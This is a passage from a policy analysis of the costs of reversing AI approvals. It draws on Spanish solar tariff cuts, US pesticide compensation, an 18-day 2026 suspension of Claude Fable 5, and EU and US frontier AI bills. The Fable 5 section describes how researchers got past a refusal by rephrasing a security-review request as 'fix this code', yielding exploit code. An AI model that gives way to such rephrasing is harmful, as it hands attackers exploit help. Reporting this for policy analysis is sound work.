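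An AI law could let a minister overrule a licensing tribunal only if the minister publishes the reasons and wins a parliamentary vote within 30 days. A minister who had learnt of a severe danger would probably go through this procedure, while one who only wanted to exploit the discovery that a developer's safeguard was cheap might not. If the danger was too urgent to wait 30 days, the minister could suspend the licence immediately, and the suspension would lapse if parliament voted against it. The procedure would be a much weaker deterrent to a government with a large and obedient majority, which could also repeal it.

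## What reversal costs and who pays

Even when a government is right to override a licence, somebody bears the loss. The worked examples so far have used a single number for reversal cost, but in practice the cost has several parts, which fall on different people at different times.

| Cost | Who bears it first | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Investment that the developer can't put to another use | The developer and its investors | At once |
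| Disruption to users and dependent businesses | Customers, and their own customers | At once, until they have switched |
| Dearer capital | Developers of later projects, and their customers | Over years |
| Lost disclosure | The public, because the regulator knows less | Over years, mostly out of sight |
| Damage to the regulator's standing | The regulator | When it next makes a promise |

Some of these losses are easy to count twice. Suppose a developer spent $500 million training a model that would have brought in $800 million after running costs, and the regulator withdraws the model before any sales. The developer is $800 million worse off than if it had kept its licence, not $1.3 billion, because it had already spent the $500 million. If its customers then buy an equally good model from a rival, the rival gains much of what the developer loses.

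The regulator has to weigh these costs against the harm a bad approval does while it stays in force. Delay adds to that harm, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the cost of reversal or makes the decision better informed. If a system does a net harm of 10 units per year and an orderly wind-down would cut the cost of reversal from 6 units to 3, the wind-down is worthwhile only if it takes less than about three and a half months.

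### Spain's cuts to renewable energy support

In 2007 Spain offered the owners of small solar plants about 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, roughly ten times the wholesale price of electricity. The decree stated that later reviews of the tariff would not apply to plants already running. The government wanted 371 megawatts of solar panels by 2010, but investors had built more than 3,000 by the end of 2008. Their rush to build showed that the tariff was far higher than they needed.

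Consumers' bills did not cover the cost of the electricity system, and by 2013 the accumulated shortfall had passed €25 billion. Solar power was one of several causes. In 2010 the government capped the hours of output that earned the tariff, and in 2013 it abolished the tariff for both existing and new plants. Instead, each plant would get a pre-tax return of about 7.4 per cent on the standard cost of a plant of its type, taking into account what it had already earned.

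Spanish courts upheld the cuts, reasoning that the law had promised investors only a reasonable return. Foreign investors could also go to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, and they filed about 50 claims. Spain won some of these, including an early case about the 2010 changes. It lost more than 20 others, with awards totalling over €1.5 billion before interest. Several tribunals also thought investors could expect only a reasonable return, so they awarded much less than the investors had claimed. Spanish households that had borrowed to buy panels could not use the treaty against their own government.

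Most of the awards remained unpaid in 2026. The European Commission decided in March 2025 that paying one €101 million award would be illegal state aid. Courts in the United States, Britain and Australia have rejected Spain's claims of immunity from enforcement proceedings, so creditors have looked for Spanish assets abroad. One creditor reportedly collected about €32 million in 2025 from air-traffic charges owed to Spain. A right to damages, like the one the American thrifts won in Winstar, may therefore be worth much less to an investor than the amount awarded.

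The effect on later investment is harder to measure. Spain built very little solar capacity for several years after 2012, but it had also stopped offering support to new plants that year and was in a debt crisis. In a 2022 *Energy Policy* study comparing European countries, Lars Sendstad and colleagues estimated that retroactive cuts reduced the rate of investment by about 45 per cent for solar power and 16 per cent for onshore wind. Governments tend to make such cuts when their finances are weak, which would discourage investors anyway, so the estimates may include some of that effect. Investors had returned to Spain in large numbers by 2019, but by then solar panels were so cheap that new plants depended less on a government's promise.

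A rough calculation suggests why a government might still think the cuts worthwhile. Suppose the cuts raised the cost of capital for new plants from 5 to 7 per cent. A plant costing €1 billion would then have to earn about €86 million a year over 25 years, instead of €71 million. If the cuts saved Spain €1 billion a year, it would have to finance about €67 billion of new plants at the higher rate before the extra cost cancelled the saving.

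Most of the saving, however, moved money from investors to consumers, while society as a whole lost the benefit of plants that nobody built. The government that made the cuts got the credit for lower bills, and later governments had to deal with the arbitration claims.

Spain changed its solar terms to save money, not because it had discovered that solar panels were dangerous. Investors might react less strongly if an AI regulator tightened a licence after a serious incident, because they would learn less about how it treats safe projects. They might react just as strongly if they suspected that the regulator was using the incident as an excuse.

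### Buying back banned pesticides

In theory, compensation lets a regulator reverse a bad approval without deterring good projects. The United States tried this with pesticides under a 1972 law, which required the EPA to compensate owners of a pesticide if the agency suspended it as an imminent hazard and then cancelled its registration. The payment was based on what the owner's remaining stock had cost. The EPA also had to accept stocks of such pesticides for disposal. A manufacturer lost its right to payment if it knew of facts showing that the product should not be registered and kept producing it without promptly telling the agency.

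The EPA faced bills after it suspended uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T in 1979, the fumigant EDB in 1983 and the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986. Dinoseb could cause birth defects in the children of exposed farmworkers. Compensating the owners of dinoseb stock and destroying it cost tens of millions of dollars. Critics argued that banning one widely used product could use up the pesticide programme's annual budget.

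Having to pay these costs could distort the EPA's decision. Suppose that letting farmers use up the remaining stock of a pesticide would do $30 million of net harm, while a ban would require $40 million in compensation and $10 million for disposal. Society would gain $20 million from the ban, since the compensation only moves money from taxpayers to owners. But the EPA would have to find $50 million, which it could avoid by cancelling the product without suspending it first and letting farmers use what they had. The law therefore penalised the EPA for using suspension, its fastest power.

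Compensation can also encourage people to hold more of a suspect product. Suppose a distributor can buy $1 million of a pesticide and resell it at a profit of $100,000, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the EPA will ban it first. Without compensation, the distributor expects to lose $120,000 and doesn't buy. If the government would refund the purchase price after a ban, the distributor expects to make $80,000, so it buys, and a ban would then cost the government more.

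Congress restricted the payments in 1988, mainly to stop taxpayers and the EPA from bearing the cost of manufacturers' failed products. Farmers and other end users could still get compensation, but from a general Treasury fund for legal claims instead of the EPA's budget. Manufacturers and distributors got nothing unless Congress voted money specifically for them. A distributor could usually get its money back from its supplier, unless the supplier had warned it in writing that it would not reimburse it.

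After 1988, the EPA made no emergency suspensions until August 2024, when it suspended the weedkiller DCPA because of the risk to unborn babies. The manufacturer had taken years to supply a study of the effects on the thyroid that the EPA had asked for in 2013. If the payments had been the main deterrent, suspensions should have increased after 1988, so the payments can't have been the only one. Nor did they always deter the EPA, which made three suspensions before 1988. They may still have mattered, because once manufacturers could no longer expect a payment, they had more reason to agree to a voluntary phase-out, which would have made emergency orders less necessary.

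The pesticide record supports a narrower case for compensation than the theory does. Compensation can protect people who relied on an approval, but it distorts the regulator's choice if the regulator pays, and it makes people less cautious if it covers those who could have foreseen the ban. An AI scheme modelled on the 1988 law would use general government funds to compensate a clinic for the cost of changing models, while the developer bore its own loss. The scheme would not reduce the chilling effect on developers, which was the original reason for paying them.

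### Hosted models and released weights

How much harm a regulator can stop by withdrawing an AI model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can cut off users' access within minutes and restore it just as easily. The developer still has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so its staff can keep using the model unless the withdrawal order covers them too. Withdrawal also doesn't stop a thief who already has a copy of the weights.

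When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the files and forbid companies to use them. Hospitals and banks would probably obey, but a criminal with a copy would keep using it. The order would therefore impose most of the reversal cost and prevent only part of the harm.

In the earlier worked example, society lost 20 from a harmful system over the second period and 6 from reversing its approval. If the developer hosts the model, reversal prevents all the harm, for a net gain of 14. If the developer had already released the weights and an order prevented only a fifth of the harm, reversal would avoid a loss of 4 but cause a loss of 6. The regulator would then do better to leave the approval in place, so the decision that matters is the one it makes before the release.

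Integration raises the cost of reversal for both kinds of model. A company that uses a model to draft emails can switch to another in an afternoon, but a bank that has built fraud checks around one model has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and perhaps satisfy its own regulator again. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, recommends software that lets a business switch between AI providers. Such precautions cost money every year, and some of the benefit goes to others, because a regulator can act more readily when customers can switch to another provider. Businesses will therefore tend to spend too little on them, so a licence could require a tested fallback wherever a failure would endanger the public.

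### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government letter at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

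Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered it to cut off American users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

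The suspension was a regulatory reversal, even though the government had never licensed Fable 5. Officials had helped test the model's safeguards before launch and then let the launch go ahead. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Because Anthropic had no licensing terms to rely on, the case can show the costs of withdrawal but not of breaking a formal promise.

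Anthropic and the administration disagree about the grounds for the order, which followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the model refused to review some code for security issues, the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Mythos 5's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

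Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for outsiders to check, since many of those models are publicly available, whereas the officials gave Fox Business no test results. But the company had an interest in the outcome, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The government and Anthropic were already in dispute over military use of its models. Outsiders can't tell how much the decision depended on new evidence, the company's response or politics, so other developers could not easily learn from it how to keep their own models on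 sale.

The direct costs are poorly documented. Indian executives told NDTV that teams had lost access overnight and that whole business processes could be disrupted, but gave no figures. Few companies could have rebuilt much around Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Companies that had connected either model to their own software also faced legal work. Greenberg Traurig warned that they might need controls on internal tools and automated agents that could pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

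Some customers had paid for more expensive plans to get Fable 5. Those who upgraded after its release could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based on users' posts, found that some Americans were still waiting for their money, while customers in the European Union had more success because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service.

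About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend networks. That loss helped protect everyone else if the government was right about the danger, but if Anthropic was right, attackers could still get the same help from other models.

The suspension also came just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated that lifting the controls raised the low end of its range for the company's value in 90 days from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one forecaster's model and do not measure money lost. Based on them, the order seems to have mainly increased the risk of a bad outcome, and some of that risk seems to have remained after it was lifted.

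In its share prospectus, Anthropic mentions the order and warns that similar actions could recur and harm its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported in October. Anthropic also warns of "material revenue losses" there, but in connection with earlier events, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defence Department labelled it a supply-chain risk.

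Four days after the order, the technology analyst David Linthicum predicted in Fortune (2026) that the episode would have a chilling effect, because OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. The episode's effect on disclosure is also uncertain. Anthropic afterwards promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of serious ways around their safeguards, so officials may now learn more from the company. But the decisive report came from Amazon's researchers, and a company that tests a partner's model may be more reluctant to share its findings if one report can take the model off the market.

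Whether the suspension was worthwhile depends on how much danger it removed. If it cost $1 billion in total and the government feared a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion, the suspension had to reduce the chance of that attack by more than one percentage point to be justified. If other models gave attackers the same help, it barely reduced the chance.

Even if the danger was real, the government might have removed it with less disruption. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier took time to build and blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so users still face some disruption. While building it, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming requests to the older model and left Fable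 5 running for everything else. A licence could require developers to prepare such partial shutdowns before release, including a way to separate groups of customers, so that a regulator urgently concerned about one ability would not have to withdraw the whole model.

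## What frontier AI laws and bills promise developers

When the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic had no licence it could ask a court to enforce. Most frontier developers were still in that position in December 2026. Some laws provided for certificates or audits, and at least half a dozen proposals were circulating in Congress, but hardly any of them promised not to change a developer's terms. They mostly specified which official may stop a system, on what evidence, for how long, and whether a judge reviews the decision. Such rules can still be valuable to a developer, because a government that may stop a system only on narrow grounds has in effect promised not to stop it on others.

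### Europe's certificates and commitments

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has something close to a fixed-term licence. Companies that sell high-risk AI, such as software in some medical devices, must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an approved organisation called a notified body checks this and issues a certificate. The certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products that already had their own EU safety rules, and up to four years for other listed uses, such as identifying people by their faces. To renew it, the company must go through another assessment.

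If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline. The notified body must give reasons, and the company can appeal. A certificate therefore gives the company some protection against a notified body that simply changes its mind.

The EU AI Act gives developers much less protection against the government. Under Article 82, a national authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and the European Commission decides whether the measure was justified. The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts, but in an emergency the authority can act first and hear from the company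 later. The Act provides no compensation. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows yet how readily authorities will use Article 82.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't need a certificate. The Commission supervises them through its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their developers. It can also demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but oddly it can order a withdrawal, the harsher measure, wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a withdrawal anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

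One provision of the EU AI Act resembles a promise. If a developer offers to reduce a serious risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, but it lets the Commission reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. The AI Act doesn't list any grounds for reopening. A developer might take that to mean the promise is firmer, but the Commission could argue that its declaration covered only the risk it knew about at the time.

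The Act gives more protection to companies in regulatory sandboxes, where they develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act. The authority can still stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce, and the company remains liable for any damage. Protecting companies from fines while letting the authority act on danger is roughly what would encourage an honest developer to report a fault.

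Outside a sandbox, the Commission often depends on developers to tell it about incidents, and their duty to report has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the law and AI think tank LawAI, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian Medicare break-in. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about what developers must report may be part of the reason. If so, clearer reporting rules might help the Commission more than a promise about how it will treat what it learns.

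### State certificates and audits

American states have mostly required AI developers to disclose information rather than seek permission. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank. AEI argues that disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Developers under these laws have no licence to lose, but they also have no assurance that the state won't use their disclosures to justify stricter duties the following year.

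Private certification could give developers a more definite promise. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a government commission license private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteered. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could also withdraw it if the developer broke the body's standards. The commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored such breaches.

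This bargain is easier for a government to keep than a promise to leave a licence unchanged, because it covers who pays for harm and leaves the government free to stop the sale of a dangerous model. But victims would bear the cost, since they could no longer recover their losses from the developer and might never find whoever misused the model.

A California bill, SB 813, took up a similar idea. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. AB 1405, in its original form, required auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. California enacted both measures in September 2026.

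The value of such a certificate to a developer depends on the date on which a court requires the developer to have held it. If protection depends on holding the certificate when an injury happens, a later withdrawal doesn't remove protection for earlier injuries, though the developer has no guarantee of protection for future ones. EU courts make a similar distinction between revoking an approval retroactively and ending it for the future.

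Illinois's SB 315 also covers outside audits. A state can learn a good deal about a developer from an audit without promising anything in return, but the audit does nothing to weaken the ratchet effect.

Congress could also override state terms altogether. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill discussed below, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targeted. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two original sponsors, has since revised it so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

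### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would not require developers to get a licence. Its most important protection for developers is a detailed procedure for stopping a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a model that was never meant for release, like the OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal.

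The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would require a written finding that gives facts and reasons. The table shows the slowest timetable the bill allows.

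| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order reaches the developer and takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 44 | Last day for the Secretary to issue a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

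A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could shorten this by about a week. The Secretary could renew a final order for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. A second provisional order against the same activity would need materially different facts, so the Secretary could not keep a model off the market with a series of provisional orders.

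At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also run the hearing. Before a final order, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. Under this bill, a suspension as long as Fable 5's 18 days could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

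The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. The court could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgment under this test, so a developer with a plausible but different interpretation of the same results would probably lose.

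An order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but the harm itself could be years away. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with certain weapons, certain attacks or crimes without human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Because this test applies to the risk rather than the harm, a Secretary could argue that the risk of a distant harm already exists.

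The definition would also affect a dispute like the one over Fable 5, in which Anthropic argued that eight other models could write the same exploit code. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot would not count. However, help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that a rival's public model already makes that help available. The Secretary would decide between these readings first, and the model might be off the market for weeks before a court ruled.

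Some provisions would limit these orders. The Secretary could restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access, and could make the restriction depend on whether particular safeguards were in place. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met or the risk had passed. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. This part of the bill provides no compensation, so the developer would bear its own losses.

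The strongest protection is a clause making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask the court to block any other attempt. If the law had applied in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls on Fable 5 for that reason.

The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. A government could say that it was instead protecting a technological lead over China or choosing its own suppliers, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. A later Congress could also bypass the clause. The bill provides that no other law authorises such action unless that law refers to this section by name, but the Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress can't impose that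 kind of requirement on a later one.

### What the auditors report

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. These audits would reveal most of the developers' private safety data. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If new information showed that an earlier favourable report no longer held, the auditor would have 7 days to send a supplementary report. The auditor could therefore start the reopening even if the developer objected.

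The department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This reduces the risk that developers will hire the most lenient auditor. It may also lead auditors to recommend more safeguards than they think necessary, because losing a customer over strict demands would be less serious than losing their licence.

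The bill does more to keep the reports from competitors than to limit how the regulator uses them. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public versions can leave out trade secrets and security details. State attorneys general who sign up can also receive the reports. But the department would have to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, and the U.S. House of Representatives text does not prevent the department from using what one developer revealed to write stricter requirements for all developers. The ratchet effect could therefore occur at each review.

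What the department's standard requires can also change without a new rule. An auditor must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a later estimate of the risk is higher, the same precautions may fail, so the developer has no assurance that precautions that pass this year will pass next year. It could hardly expect that assurance, since the purpose of the audit is to discover whether the risk has changed.

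An honest developer would gain a little from the July bill. A false statement in a report to the department could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Developers would also get a chance to fix a problem before an order, and one that had already prepared a repair could make better use of that chance. But the order would depend only on the danger, so a developer that reported a fault could face the same suspension as one that hid it.

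The revised FRONTIER Act goes further on reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes.

### Licences, inspectors and judges

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by setting up a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verification organisations and a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Of the main American bills, it raises the question of keeping licensing terms most directly, because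 the regulator could later regret an approval it had given.

A licence to release a model would still leave out much of what a developer does before release. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is meant to cover that earlier work. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon after. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

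The SAFE AI draft would also let a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A regulator with this power could promise developers little about their future models, because limits on growth only make sense if the regulator can adjust them to what the last model turned out to do.

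The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model before publishing the standards that a developer might use in its defence. The sponsors' outline promises due process, which a developer would need most during those months.

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), gives the government a deadline instead. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that developers would have to show a model to the National Security Agency (NSA) before releasing it or any substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

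Because the NSA would write its conditions after seeing the data, it would have no earlier promise to break. Disclosing its training and safety tests could still hurt the developer, since the agency would decide what to demand right afterwards. The default in the developer's favour also puts the public at risk, because a dangerous model could go on sale if the agency had too few staff to finish reading the file in time. The agency might avoid this by issuing hurried recommendations on day 59, much as drug approvals bunched before their deadlines.

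If only substantial modifications trigger a new review, a developer may also be able to avoid the delay by making ten small updates instead of one large one. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department defined "substantial" and whether it added small changes together.

Anthropic has circulated a bill that *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the American law firm Baker Botts, describes as an early, private draft. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and "near-term" danger that it would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping from its developer. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend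 it.

The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft is close to the FRONTIER Act's, but a judge decides before the model stops. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge may consider the matter weeks after the model stops. The draft's use of "near-term" could also exclude distant dangers that the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" seems to include. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on this scale. The government might still have been able to act, because the test concerns what a model might do next.

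Two other proposals would give officials much wider powers. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet the bill might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

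Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would go furthest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, in which every AI company would need a public charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and charters would need reapproval every 10 years. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release, and federal inspectors could shut a system down by direct order.

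The ten-year charter would apply to the company and not to any of its models, so a developer could hold a valid charter while inspectors switched off everything it sold. The term would mainly matter to investors, who would know that an ordinary review could not end the company's right to exist before a given date. Congress could still remove that protection sooner by amending the charter law.

None of these proposals was law in December 2026. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need 290 and 67 to override a presidential veto without Republican help. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing,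 Calls for Federal Oversight* reports.

### Approval without a licensing law

Trump's administration had nonetheless moved some way towards licensing. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Scientific American). The arrangement was voluntary, and according to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

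By the autumn, Conner (2026) was calling the voluntary system a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. A voluntary system can probably work this way because the government can act against a company that declines. After Fable 5, every developer knew that officials could take a model off the market within hours, so a request to wait for their approval was hard to refuse.

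In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework behind the system. Conner listed several questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covered and who was allowed to see it. A developer might have received private assurances about how the government would use its data. But without published terms, other developers could not tell whether the government had kept those assurances, and they would have to rely on rumour to judge whether it keeps its word.

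No public evidence shows that officials tightened a developer's terms because of safety data the developer gave them. The nearest case is Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers supplied the report behind that order, so it can't show how the government treats a developer's own disclosures.

The government's demands on developers as a group seem to have grown. In September the administration and leading AI companies reached an agreement on safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". By early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The companies had already accepted outside auditing in principle, so the deadline may only have put a date on an existing promise. Officials may also have set it in response to what they had learnt from that year's incidents. An outsider would need dated copies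 of the government's demands from before and after it received the companies' data to tell these explanations apart.

### The terms side by side

The table leaves out the state laws, which require disclosure or provide for certification and audits.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can stop a system, and why | Timing and protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: certificates | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | A notified body, if the system no longer meets the requirements | Up to four or five years; time to correct faults; appeal |
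| EU AI Act: compliant systems | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | A national authority, if the system still presents a risk | Hearing first unless urgent; review by the Commission |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Law | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | Talks may come first; binding commitments can close the matter |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90; hearing by the Secretary, then a court |
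| MONITOR Act | Bill | A Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Decision comes before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency powers almost at once; most other rules after 18 months |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | The government, if the developer doesn't carry out NSA recommendations | 30 days plus 30; release allowed if the government is late |
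| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | Companies report covered incidents within 15 days |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, above a harm threshold | Judge decides first; other agencies excluded |
| AI charters | Framework without bill text | Inspectors, by direct order | Charter lasts 10 years before reapproval |
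| Order of 2 June | Executive order, voluntary on paper | Officials, under an unpublished framework | Up to 30 days for assessment |

The measures are most alike on compensation. Neither the EU Act nor the emergency section of the July FRONTIER Act compensates a developer whose model is stopped, and the published descriptions of the other proposals mention no such payment. Compensation was the best remedy for the chilling effect in the economic models described earlier. Legislators may have decided that large AI companies don't need it, and they are probably right about a company's most profitable models.

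Fees and liability mostly raise the developer's costs. Charter fees would fund Jayapal's new authority, and the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. That liability would give a developer its own reason to withdraw a dangerous model before the government asked, so the exact wording of the emergency powers would matter less.

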